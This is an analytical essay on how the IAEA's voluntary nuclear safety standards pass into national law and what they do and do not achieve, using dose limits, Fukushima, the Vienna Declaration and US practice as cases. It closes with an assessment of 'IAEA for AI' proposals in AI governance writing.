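# The IAEA's non-binding safety standards as a precedent for voluntary international AI norms

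## What are the IAEA safety standards, and how do they become national law?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology. It publishes safety standards for nuclear reactors, radioactive waste, medical radiation and the transport of radioactive material. No state has to follow these standards, but many write them into their own laws and licences. Some writers on AI governance, including some who want an "IAEA for AI", cite that record as evidence that voluntary international norms for AI could work too.

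The IAEA's safety standards are separate from its safeguards, the inspection and accounting system through which it checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Agency's founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, covers safeguards in Article III.A.5 and safety standards in Article III.A.6. In closely parallel words, these articles allow the Agency to apply either to projects it assists, and elsewhere only when states ask. The two differ in what states signed afterwards. Tonhauser, then head of the Agency's nuclear and treaty law section, wrote in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting* (2009) that safeguards rest mostly on agreements between the Agency and individual states and on multilateral treaties. No comparable set of agreements obliges states to follow the safety standards as such.

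The standards are soft law, meaning written international norms that states are expected to follow but that do not legally bind them. Hard law means binding norms, such as treaties in force and national statutes. Soft law can become binding through incorporation, in which a legislature, a regulator or the parties to a treaty copy a soft-law text into a new instrument or refer to it there. The text then binds whoever falls under that instrument.

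### Three tiers, and the words that mark them

Article III.A.6 of the IAEA Statute authorises the Agency to "establish or adopt" standards of safety to protect health and minimise danger to life and property, in consultation with the relevant United Nations bodies. The Agency began this work in 1958 and by 2018 counted about 130 safety standards. The standards form a hierarchy, described in the front pages of the IAEA's *Radiation Protection and Safety of Radiation Sources* (2011).

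The Safety Fundamentals, the top tier of the standards, briefly state an objective and principles. Principle 1, for example, places the prime responsibility for safety on the person or organisation responsible for the facility or activity, and Principle 2 calls for an effective legal framework with an independent regulator. The Safety Requirements, the next tier, use "shall" to set out what operators, regulators and governments have to do to satisfy the principles. The Safety Guides, the bottom and most detailed tier, use "should" to recommend ways of meeting the Requirements, and their users may take equivalent alternative measures instead.

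The IAEA's Requirements use the word "shall", even though they are not binding by default, partly because the drafters had national legislators in mind. According to the IAEA, the format and style of the Requirements make them easier to use in building a national regulatory framework. A ministry can copy a "shall" sentence with little rewriting into a regulation, where it becomes binding. A "should" sentence suits a regulator's guidance better, since it lets the operator show that another method works as well.

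### From draft to the Board of Governors

The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) lists 14 steps for producing a standard, with a minimum time for each. First, an official in the Agency's Secretariat writes a proposal, based on an analysis of gaps in the series or of users' experience with an existing text. Before anyone drafts the standard, the proposal goes to an internal committee, then to one or more expert review committees, which cover nuclear safety, radiation safety, waste, transport and emergency preparedness, and finally to the Commission on Safety Standards, a body of senior officials that oversees the programme.

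Drafting takes up to a year and involves outside experts. Once the review committees clear the draft, the Agency sends it to all member states, which normally have 120 days to comment. Under the manual, each government is expected to consult its national stakeholders and send in one combined response. The official in charge records in a table how each comment was resolved, the committees check the table, and the Commission endorses the text. Only the Safety Fundamentals and Safety Requirements then go to the Board of Governors, the body of member-state governments that directs the Agency. The Director General issues Safety Guides without sending them to the Board.

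The minimum times add up to 31 to 44 months, but a standard can take much longer. In September 2005, the Agency's General Conference asked for the revision that became GSR Part 3, the Requirements volume on radiation protection. Drafting meetings started in early 2007, member states received the text in January 2010, four review committees approved it that November and December, and the Commission endorsed it in May 2011. The Board established it as a standard on 12 September 2011, six years after the request, but only as an interim edition. The final edition, the IAEA's *Radiation Protection and Safety of Radiation Sources* (2014), had to wait for approval from seven co-sponsoring organisations, including the World Health Organization and the European Commission.

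Who takes part in drafting the standards probably matters as much as the number of steps. At first, the Agency's leadership chose committee members for their technical competence alone. It later invited every member state to nominate people, which Tonhauser said was meant to promote broader adherence to the standards. The committees decide by consensus and work only in English, and lawyers take no part. The Commission's members are senior officials responsible for setting standards in their own countries. So the people who agree on the soft-law text are often the ones who later write, or advise on, the national rule, after their objections have been answered.

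In its long-term plan for the standards, the IAEA (2025) called for a more flexible and quicker process, in which the time spent on a text would depend on how novel, complex and important for safety its subject is. It also argued for keeping the standards stable, because states may have built parts of the Fundamentals and Requirements into their regulations. Under the plan, a new or emerging topic must reach a certain maturity before the Agency issues a Safety Guide on it. Where knowledge or experience is limited, the Agency should consider a less formal publication.

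### Whom the standards bind

Under the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles*, which makes up the top tier of the standards, the principles bind the IAEA in its own operations and bind states in operations it assists. States may adopt them "at their own discretion" for their other activities. The same rule covers the rest of the series.

Under Article III.A.6, an assisted operation is one that uses materials, services, equipment, facilities or information that the Agency has supplied or arranged, or that it controls or supervises. The parties to a bilateral or multilateral arrangement may also ask the Agency to apply the standards to it, and a single state may ask the same for any of its nuclear activities. A hospital that obtains a radiotherapy source through the Agency thus comes under the standards, while a power reactor that a state builds without Agency help does not, unless the state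 requests it. The binding part of the system therefore applies mainly to countries that need assistance, and hardly at all to those with large nuclear industries of their own.

Many of the standards apply mainly to new facilities, and the IAEA accepts that some existing ones, built to earlier standards, may not fully meet them. Each state also decides what to do about those facilities.

### The routes into binding law

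The Statute's own route for applying the standards to a state is the assistance agreement. A state that wants help with a project applies to the Board, which must consider whether the proposed health and safety standards are adequate before approving it. Under Article XII, the Agency may then examine the facility's design, require the state to observe the safety measures it prescribes, and send inspectors. If the state does not correct a breach within a reasonable time, the Agency can suspend its help and take back the materials and equipment. The Board also reports breaches to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. These powers are strong on paper, and many of them are also used for safeguards.

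A simpler incentive applies before a project begins. According to IAEA training slides (2017), the Board and the General Conference asked that projects involving radiation sources come up for approval only if the country had reached a minimum level of radiation safety, and that the same test apply before the Agency clears any purchase of sources. A state that wants the equipment therefore has a reason to put its rules in order first.

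The standards have been incorporated into binding law most extensively in transport. The Agency's regulations for the safe transport of radioactive material, now numbered SSR-6, supply the radioactive-material provisions of the UN's model recommendations on dangerous goods, which are also non-binding. But the International Maritime Organization uses the same provisions in its rules for sea cargo, and the International Civil Aviation Organization uses them in its rules for air cargo. Tonhauser lists the European agreements on carriage by road (ADR) and by rail (RID) among the regional instruments that draw on them. Carriers and states must obey these codes under the treaties behind them, so a state can be bound by IAEA wording without having decided to adopt an IAEA standard.

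Shared transport standards are attractive because a package that crosses four borders cannot be built to four different designs. Governments seem to recognise this. Tonhauser reported more than 120 members on the transport committee in 2009, compared with about 35 on each of the others.

Europe has another path through Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose members are the EU states. The Euratom Treaty requires "basic standards" for radiation protection. The Council of the European Union issues them as directives, which member states must carry out in national law, with no discretion on the points a directive settles. The current one, *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013), replaced five earlier directives. It covers much the same ground as the IAEA's GSR Part 3, which the European Commission helped to draft and co-sponsored while the EU was preparing its own text.

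Elsewhere, governments usually copy the standards into their regulations or cite them there. In his foreword to the 2011 volume, the Agency's Director General, Yukiya Amano, wrote that many states had decided to adopt the standards for use in their national regulations. The Agency also helps states draft nuclear legislation, and by Tonhauser's count more than 100 member states had received this help by 2009. South Africa's regulations on radioactive substances contain the same basic dose limits as the international texts. The drawback of copying is that when the Agency revises a standard, the copy keeps the old wording until someone amends it.

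The loosest way to use the standards is as a benchmark. The United Kingdom's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), does not claim that the standards bind it. ONR explains on its page *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* that it compared its own Safety Assessment Principles with the standards when it last reviewed them, and that it does the same with the technical guides beneath those principles. Officials have to notice any gap between their principles and the international text and decide whether they can defend it, but no IAEA text becomes British law this way. ONR also coordinates British comments on IAEA drafts, so it helps shape the standards against which it measures itself. European regulators, through their association WENRA, also drew on the standards for a set of common reference levels.

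Two further instruments support all these routes, a treaty called the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the peer review missions that states can invite.

### One number from start to finish: the radiation dose limits

Dose limits are a good test of whether the standards change when they become national law, because numbers are easy to compare. The unit is the sievert (Sv), which measures radiation dose by the harm it can do to the body. A millisievert (mSv) is a thousandth of a sievert. For its standards, the IAEA assumes that the risk of cancer and hereditary effects rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe threshold, at 5% per sievert. On that assumption, a dose of 1 mSv adds a risk of about 1 in 20,000, and 20 mSv adds about 1 in 1,000.

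The figures come from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an advisory body with no authority over states. The ICRP (2007) adopted its present general recommendations, Publication 103, after eight years of discussion with scientists, regulators and users. According to the Health Physics Society, a professional association, the ICRP judged a lifetime dose of about 1 Sv to be tolerable for workers, which comes to 20 mSv a year over a fifty-year career. For flexibility, it allowed up to 50 mSv in any one year if the five-year average stays at 20 mSv. For the public, it chose 1 mSv a year. According to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, the Commission's own summary, a higher dose is possible in a single year in special circumstances if the five-year average does not exceed 1 mSv.

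The IAEA's basic safety standards have always drawn on ICRP recommendations. In 1960, two years before the Board approved the first set, the IAEA declared that it would base them on those recommendations "to the extent possible". GSR Part 3 keeps the ICRP's dose limits. *International Framework Comparison*, by the medical radiation safety group ORSIF, shows the same worker limit in both texts, and the public limit is also 1 mSv in both. But what the ICRP offered as expert advice is a "shall" requirement in GSR Part 3, approved by a board of governments and binding on states in operations that the IAEA assists.

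The Agency can change a standard quickly, as it did with the dose limit for the lens of the eye. The ICRP recommended a much lower limit on 21 April 2011, when GSR Part 3 was almost finished. The Commission on Safety Standards decided in May to include it, member states had until 7 July to comment, and the new limit was in the text that the Board established in September. The change took under five months, while the whole volume took six years. It was easier to make because it was a single number from a body that was already widely trusted, and because GSR Part 3 was still being drafted.

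The limits became stricter at the next stage. In the preamble to *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom*, the Council kept the existing annual limits but saw no further need for five-year averaging, previously the ordinary rule, except in special circumstances specified in national legislation. Article 9 therefore limits a worker's dose to 20 mSv in any single year. In those special circumstances, an authority can allow up to 50 mSv in a year if the average over any five consecutive years does not exceed 20 mSv a year. Article 12 limits the public dose to 1 mSv a year, without the ICRP's allowance for special circumstances. Each EU member state must put these limits into its own law, and its main remaining choice on the whole-body worker limit is whether to provide for the exception.

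South Africa belongs to the IAEA but not to Euratom, so no Euratom directive comes between the IAEA standards and its national law. Its rules, as reproduced in Acts Online's *Regulations relating to Group IV Hazardous Substances*, include the 20 mSv worker limit with its five-year averaging. They also set a limit of 150 mSv for the lens of the eye, a figure the ICRP abandoned in 2011.

| Text | Force | Workers, whole body | Public, whole body | Workers, lens of the eye |
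|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRP recommendations | Advice | 20 mSv a year averaged over 5 years, at most 50 in one year | 1 mSv a year, 5-year average in special circumstances | 20 mSv a year averaged over 5 years, at most 50 in one year |
| IAEA GSR Part 3 | Binding on the IAEA and on assisted operations | As ICRP | 1 mSv a year | As ICRP |
| Directive 2013/59/Euratom | Binding on EU member states | 20 mSv in any single year, up to 50 by special authorisation | 1 mSv a year | 20 mSv in a year, or 100 in 5 years with at most 50 in one year |
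| South African regulations | National law | As ICRP | 1 mSv a year | 150 mSv a year |

According to the directive's preamble, as EU Monitor reproduces it, the Council took its division of exposures into planned, emergency and existing situations directly from ICRP Publication 103. GSR Part 3 takes the same division from the same publication. Because the two texts share a source, the table is not a simple chain in which each text was copied from the one above. Officials from the European Commission also worked on both texts. It is hard to tell how much of the agreement between them is due to the IAEA, but a good part must come from the ICRP, whose numbers regulators were already using before either text existed.

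Agreement among experts does not oblige a state to follow the standards either. According to ORSIF, the United States, a founding member of the IAEA, still allows workers 50 mSv a year to the whole body, with no averaging, and 150 mSv to the lens of the eye. The whole-body limit is two and a half times the international average limit, but the Statute does not entitle the Agency to demand a change.

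## When has this soft law worked, and when has it failed?

Nobody can penalise a state for departing from the IAEA's standards, but other governments can ask it to explain why. They do this at review meetings under the Convention on Nuclear Safety and during visits by foreign regulators.

States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, after the Chernobyl disaster, and it came into force in 1996. It is legally binding and covers civil nuclear power plants, but its duties are general, including those on the regulator's independence (Article 8), siting (Article 17) and design (Article 18). *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (2015), by Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that parties must maintain a high level of safety but the treaty does not bind them to the technical benchmarks in the IAEA standards. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Law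 Institute* (2022), the Convention has no enforcement mechanism, and peer review is the main incentive to comply.

Every three years each party writes a national report, the others send questions, and delegates meet in Vienna to discuss the reports in small groups. Each group records "challenges" and "suggestions" for a country to address in its next report. This procedure is binding, and since 2012 its reporting guidelines have encouraged parties to refer to the non-binding IAEA standards.

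Most parties with something to report take the exercise seriously. For the April 2026 meeting, parties submitted 5,481 written questions and left only 79 unanswered, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026). But of the 98 parties, 11 stayed away, 13 sent no report and 33 asked no questions. The missing reports are less alarming because none of those 13 parties runs a nuclear power plant. Ukraine reported that it could only partly meet its duties because it had lost control of its Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russia occupies. The UK government complained in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that the occupation stops Ukraine's regulator from exercising control there. Russia is also a party to the Convention, but the other parties can do little under it except object.

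### How a peer review mission works

The visits, called Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) missions, examine a country's regulator and nuclear law. France hosted the first full-scope mission in 2006. Missions take place only at the host country's invitation, and the host chooses which activities they cover. The regulator first fills in a questionnaire comparing its arrangements with the IAEA standards. Senior regulators from other countries and IAEA staff study the answers, then spend a week or two interviewing officials and watching an inspection. They finish with a list of recommendations, suggestions and good practices, each tied to a passage in the standards.

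The IAEA describes the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit", and asks readers not to compare the number of recommendations that different countries receive. That probably makes governments more willing to invite a mission. It also makes it harder for a newspaper or an opposition party to use the result against a government.

Host states can later invite a follow-up mission to check how far they have carried out the recommendations. Most of the evidence on whether states do this comes from these visits, so it over-represents states that had progress to show.

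### Japan before and after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out nearly all electrical power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The fuel in three reactors overheated and melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Less than four years earlier, Japan had hosted an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission, an IAEA-organized peer review of its nuclear safety regulation.

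The mission examined the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which Japan created when it reorganised nuclear oversight after a 1999 accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers. According to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, the government set up NISA in 2001 inside the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which planned the national energy supply and was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The IAEA's Requirements already stated that a regulator "shall" be effectively independent of bodies that promote nuclear technology.

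Ten regulators from nine countries, led by the head of the French regulator, spent six days on the main mission in June 2007. In their report, the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), they found NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency, in line with the Requirements, and merely suggested that the law could reflect this more clearly in future. They recommended more firmly that Japan clarify the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that double-checked NISA's licensing work. They also praised Japan for continually improving its legal framework.

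The team did notice that Japan had no legal rules for accidents more severe than its plants were designed to withstand, the gap that would matter most in 2011. Japan had no such rules because officials considered the plants safe enough already. The team suggested that it needed them, but the summary of the mission's report listed five high-priority matters, including staff planning and relations with industry, and severe accidents were not among them.

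Japan did little about either problem. NISA stayed inside the ministry. Measures against severe accidents remained voluntary, as they had been since the government first asked operators for them in 1992. The IAEA concluded in its 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, that the mission's suggestions on severe accidents "did not stimulate further efforts". The Convention was no more effective. Hibbs points out that Japan said in its 2010 national report that it "has ensured implementation" of the treaty, when in hindsight it seems to have fallen short on regulatory independence and siting.

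The IAEA's 2015 account found Japanese rules "not fully in line with international practice" on periodic safety reviews, re-evaluation of hazards, severe accidents and safety culture. Since 2003, for example, Japan had required operators to review each plant every ten years, but they did not have to reassess external hazards such as tsunamis. TEPCO, which operated Fukushima Daiichi, had made a trial calculation using a model that a government earthquake body published in 2002. The calculation gave flood levels similar to those of March 2011, but TEPCO was still evaluating the matter when the tsunami struck and had added no further protection. A rule that forced operators to re-examine hazards and act on the results might well have led TEPCO to add protection in time.

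Following foreign practice more closely would not have fixed everything, though, because some of the failure was shared by the whole industry. In its accident plans, TEPCO assumed that mains power would soon return and that only one reactor would be in trouble at a time. The IAEA acknowledged that this was typical international practice.

Japan was also familiar with the standards. A chart in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, shows that a division of NISA held the country's seat on the IAEA committee for nuclear safety standards in June 2011. Having a seat was evidently not enough to bring Japan's own rules into line with the standards.

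The IAEA's advice became blunter after the accident. Mike Weightman, who led an IAEA team to Japan that spring, said the country's regulators had to be independent in resources and expertise as well as in structure (The Japan Times, 2011). In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which took over the scattered safety responsibilities. New rules in 2013 included mandatory measures against severe accidents and periodic safety reviews aligned with the IAEA standards.

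Japan took longer to act on other old advice. The 2007 team had wanted inspectors to be free to choose when and where they inspected, and a new mission raised the inspection system again in January 2016. A follow-up team reported "considerable headway" in 2020, according to World Nuclear News in *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*. That was nearly thirteen years after the first advice. The accident in the intervening years prompted Japan to rebuild its regulation, and the standards gave it a template.

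### The Swiss amendment and the Vienna Declaration

The Fukushima accident also soon prompted Russia and Switzerland to propose making IAEA standards and peer reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected the idea as an intrusion on their sovereignty, according to Hibbs.

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower change, an amendment to Article 18 of the Convention. It would have required new plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination of land outside the site. The next sentence, which was more contentious, applied the same objectives to existing plants so that states would identify and make "appropriate safety improvements".

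Supporters, most of them European, thought the Convention's peer review was too soft to produce real improvements and that Fukushima had proved it. Their own regulators had for years made owners upgrade old reactors, and had not found the cost prohibitive. Hibbs adds that this was easier in Europe because plants there operated in heavily regulated monopoly markets, unlike American plants.

The United States led the opposition, and Fredrik Dahl of Reuters reported in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* that Russia and Canada also opposed the proposed amendment. Opponents argued that upgrading older reactors to the latest standard would be so expensive or impractical that many would have to close. The Japan Times (2015) reported that they also warned the amendment would stall in national parliaments. This was a fair concern, because an amendment needs ratification by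 three quarters of the parties and then binds only those that have ratified it. Some also feared that detailed obligations would drive states out of the treaty.

Commercial interests played a part too. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor is designed to hold molten fuel inside the reactor vessel, while French and Russian designs catch it in a structure underneath. Each vendor wanted its government to make sure a new rule would not favour a rival's design.

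At a conference on 9 February 2015, the parties dropped the amendment and adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus. Its first principle keeps the Swiss objective for new plants. For existing plants, the declaration calls for regular safety assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The third principle is that national rules "are to take into account the relevant IAEA Safety Standards". The parties also agreed to report on these principles at future review meetings. The full text is in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) on the conference.

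Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who presided over the conference and now heads the IAEA, had warned against a "two speed" regime. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss regulator ENSI, came to a similar view. He said a forced vote would have been counterproductive because the United States, China and India could have declined to ratify, leaving a large share of the world's reactors exempt. But he also told Bloomberg, in *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, that the goal of improving safety worldwide had not been achieved. The French regulator regretted that the Declaration added no legal obligations, while the German Environment Ministry called the conference a success and pointed to the new reporting duty.

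Wanner was probably right about the vote, because a treaty rule that covered only the states already following it would have changed little. But it is hard to tell how much the Declaration has changed either. In April 2026 the parties reaffirmed it and noted that their national reports "confirmed continued alignment" with its principles. Those reports are the parties' own accounts of their conduct, like the one Japan submitted in 2010.

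### The United States goes its own way

The US limit of 50 mSv a year for workers shows how far a powerful state can depart from the standards without consequences. The United States has long kept this limit while helping to write the standards and sending its regulators on missions to other countries.

The United States may yet break more sharply with the IAEA's standards. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider its reliance on the no-threshold assumption behind those standards. It also told the NRC to reconsider the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the limit.

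Article 15 of the Convention lets each party set its own dose limits, so a US limit of 50 mSv or higher breaks no treaty. But the same article obliges parties to keep exposure from nuclear plants as low as reasonably achievable. If the United States abandoned that principle for its power plants, it would depart from hard law, though the other parties could still only ask questions about it.

The United States remains in the Convention's peer review process. It took part in the April 2026 review meeting, and in May the NRC published *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's latest submission under the Convention.

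### Does adoption show influence?

Abbott and Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) offers an explanation for this mixture of treaty and guidance. It describes international rules by how strongly they bind states, how precise they are, and how much power states delegate to a third party to interpret and apply them. Hard law makes promises more credible, but it is slow to negotiate and limits states' freedom. States therefore tend to choose softer forms when they worry about losing that freedom, when they are unsure of a rule's consequences, or when their interests differ too much for a binding deal.

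Nuclear safety fits this well. The Convention places only imprecise obligations on states, and the more precise standards are voluntary. Neither gives an outside body the power to rule on a state's conduct. The Swiss amendment would have made an obligation more precise, but it failed over existing reactors, where the costs were highest and most uneven.

States' reasons for choosing soft law don't show whether it changes what they do. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states may comply so readily because they sign agreements that ask little of them. They were responding to scholars who had argued that enforcement matters little because states mostly keep their agreements without any threat of punishment. Downs and colleagues measured the "depth" of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have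 done without it. They argued that deeper agreements give states more to gain by cheating and so need more enforcement.

Much of the nuclear record looks shallow by this measure. The ICRP had already recommended largely the same dose limits, and shippers mostly follow the transport rules without enforcement because they need them. States often held back when following or strengthening the standards would have been costly, as Japan did on severe accidents, the United States on dose limits, and countries with old reactors on the Swiss amendment.

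Shallow standards can still be useful. A country starting to use radiation sources may have no rules, and any it wrote alone could easily have been worse or come years later. Japan's 2013 reforms also moved its rules a long way towards the IAEA text in a short time. There is fairly good evidence that the standards help willing governments regulate better and more alike, but much weaker evidence that they influence governments that do not want to change. A stronger test would compare national rules before and after a standard that required something expensive.

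### Six conditions behind the nuclear record

Six conditions seem to explain much of the success the standards have had. The list is a synthesis of the cases above, and no single study has tested it.

1. States are exposed to accidents in other countries. Chernobyl led to four safety conventions, and governments far from Japan ordered new checks of their own plants after Fukushima. As the IAEA (2022) notes in a brief on nuclear safety law, even states without nuclear power have an interest in how their neighbours run it. About 60 of the Convention's 98 parties have no nuclear power plant, open, closed or under construction.

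2. National regulators have the power to grant and withdraw licences. A standard has practical force once a regulator can make it a condition of operating. Japan showed the difference when it turned its voluntary severe-accident measures into requirements in 2013.

3. Experts agree on how to measure harm, and the engineering is mature. The sievert allows regulators everywhere to compare doses, and most reactors belong to a few well-understood types. Agreement is harder where designs diverge, as it was over molten fuel in 2015. At the 2026 review meeting the parties put off the question of which new kinds of reactor the Convention should cover.

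4. The expert community is stable. The same senior regulators tend to meet on standards committees, peer review missions and at the Convention's meetings, and so come to know each other's systems. The parties worried in 2026 that many of these people were nearing retirement.

5. Peer review is regular. Parties to the Convention have met for review since 1999, and the next meeting is due in April 2029. IRRS missions are less dependable because they need an invitation. Japan had not invited a follow-up to the 2007 mission when the accident happened.

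6. States have outside reasons to comply, from treaties, assistance, suppliers or lenders. Transport treaties, Euratom directives and the IAEA's conditions for assistance all press states to adopt rules based on the standards or close to them. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia agreed to close old Soviet-designed reactors in order to join the European Union, a far stronger inducement than any peer review. Suppliers can pull either way, as the vendors did in 2015, and the evidence on lenders is thin, partly because the World Bank refused for decades to finance nuclear power and changed its policy only in June 2025. Japan before 2011 largely met the first four conditions, and so does the United States. But neither needed the Agency's help or belonged to a body like Euratom, and both could leave the advice they disliked on the shelf.

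## How do writers on AI governance use the nuclear precedent?

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" usually mean the Agency's inspections. Only a few mean its non-binding safety standards, and some writers do not distinguish between the two. The distinction matters because some objections that would defeat an argument for inspection may not defeat one for voluntary standards.

The idea of an IAEA for AI caught on in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, and two colleagues proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful future AI systems. The news site Quartz reported that companies would first draw up a list of possible requirements for countries to implement. This step looks like soft law, but it was meant to lead to an inspectorate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recalled that UN Secretary-General António Guterres also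 proposed an equivalent of the IAEA. Altman had a second nuclear model, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a national regulator that licenses reactors.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes access as a key part of such a body. This would apply the IAEA's safeguards model to computer chips. The new body would know where the biggest data centres are, much as the IAEA keeps track of enriched uranium, and could inspect them.

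Other writers conflate the IAEA's safety standards with its safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), one of the most detailed proposals for an International AI Agency, uses the word "safeguards" for both. Belfield writes that the IAEA monitors the safety of nuclear power plants to make sure firms and states comply. The Agency mostly lacks this power, since its safety review teams come only when a state invites them and cannot compel anyone to act.

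### What the analogy is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It sorts them by whether they address the early control of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, or domestic safety regulation.

The IAEA appears most often in works on international institutions, though most of these works also stress its limits. Works on domestic safety are newer and more optimistic. They look mainly at national bodies, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and at practices such as requiring developers to show that a risk stays below a set threshold. The process by which an international text becomes a national rule falls between these two subjects, which may be one reason it gets little attention.

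Hatz thinks critics overstate the importance of the differences between AI and nuclear technology, because the analogy has uses that do not depend on close similarity. It gives writers a ready vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence. It makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since statesmen once seriously considered handing nuclear technology to an international body. It also offers warnings, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for such a body that failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to cement American dominance.

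Hatz gives a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does little to support the claim that voluntary AI standards would work. Anyone who argues that states would adopt AI standards because they freely adopted the IAEA's is predicting the same result in a new field. Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires the two fields to be closely alike, so this argument depends on a similarity that her three uses of nuclear history don't require.

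### Arguments that rest on the safety standards

Seokki Cha comes closest to taking nuclear safety as the main model. In *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (2024), he looked for lessons in how the IAEA regulates nuclear safety. Hatz counts him among the writers who see value in the Agency's functions, which include setting standards, technical research and cooperation between states. She also cites him for two limits of the comparison: software is harder to monitor than nuclear material because it is widely distributed and changes fast, and private companies dominate AI, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology.

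The nuclear safety system includes voluntary standards, a treaty with general duties, and national licences that operators must obey, so a parallel with it does not settle how binding an AI framework should be. A government could copy any one of these without the others. The voluntary standards would probably be the easiest to agree on and the weakest on their own.

In October 2023, Microsoft held a workshop with experts on several international bodies. The resulting collection, *Global Governance* (2024), includes a chapter on the IAEA by Trevor Findlay. In the foreword, the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, argue that the functions AI governance needs matter more than which institution it should imitate. One of those functions is to set common standards and help countries apply them consistently, which they say the IAEA, the International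 Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and two financial bodies do.

The foreword does not distinguish standards that states may ignore from standards that carry a penalty, so it does not directly support voluntary standards. The first chapter comes closer by describing three layers of AI governance, in which industry writes technical standards, domestic regulation builds on them, and international bodies handle issues that cross borders. Domestic law would then incorporate standards that began as voluntary, as it does in nuclear safety.

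Different people would write those texts, however. Senior regulators sit on the IAEA's committees, and governments approve its Requirements. Microsoft proposes that industry contribute heavily to the first layer, with influence from academics and civil society, because the private sector is pioneering AI. Companies do know most about their own systems, but they, including Microsoft, would be helping to write rules they must later obey.

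A simpler argument for common standards is that they save trouble. A commentary from RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, suggested that a body like the IAEA could help align diverging American and European rules. Belfield explains how this might happen through AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. If the institutes agreed on the best way to test for a particular danger, and each then built that test into its country's rules, they would have created a standard. He thinks companies would welcome this because they do not want to supply the same information in a dozen formats. Governments would want to know that other countries were not undercutting them.

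Shared rules for transporting radioactive material spread for similar reasons. But a package must meet the rules of every country it crosses, while a company can often withhold an AI product from a country whose rules it dislikes, so the pressure to agree is likely to be weaker for AI. To secure compliance, Belfield proposes that his agency monitor whether states and companies follow the standards, and that a "Secure Chips Agreement" deny advanced chips to states without a certified system of regulation.

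### Which IAEA do the critics have in mind?

Much of the criticism concerns safeguards. Ian Stewart, a nuclear policy specialist, was among the first to respond to the 2023 proposals. Hatz cites his objection that AI is digital and hard to detect. Inspectors can measure uranium, but anyone with access to a trained model can copy the file.

Belfield replies that this describes the finished model, not how it is made. He focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Writing in 2024, he projected that by 2030 the largest training runs could use 10,000 times the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and draw 5 gigawatts of electricity, which would give inspectors something large to look for. Many steps in making advanced chips also depend on one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the controlled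 nuclear goods he counted. His argument depends on computing power continuing to drive progress, and he accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken it. The argument is also weaker once a company has released a model or a thief has copied it.

The IAEA writes its safety standards for plants at known locations and leaves it to national regulators to check whether operators comply. Checking compliance therefore does not require a worldwide search for hidden facilities, though a regulator still needs access to the company and the skill to judge what it sees.

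Other critics point to the IAEA's record. Quartz called its record on controlling the spread of nuclear technology mixed, and Hatz cites the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil on the Agency's trouble with enforcement. Belfield answers that most assessments find the Agency remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards and detecting violations. Both sides are again discussing safeguards rather than the safety standards. Japan would be stronger evidence against the standards, because the Agency's advice on severe accidents changed nothing there before 2011.

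The objection about private companies, which Stewart also raised, applies less to the safety standards than to safeguards. The Agency negotiates safeguards with states, which must then answer for what happens on their territory, whereas the safety standards already apply to private operators such as TEPCO. However, the wealth and technical lead of AI companies may have no precedent among those operators.

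Disagreement about risk is a problem for both models. Hatz lists Wasil among several authors who contrast today's divided opinion on AI with the shared alarm after the bombing of Hiroshima. That alarm is weaker evidence than it looks, because it did not produce agreement on who should control the technology, and the Baruch Plan failed within a few years. The nuclear safety standards drew on a narrower consensus among radiation experts about how to measure doses and how much was tolerable.

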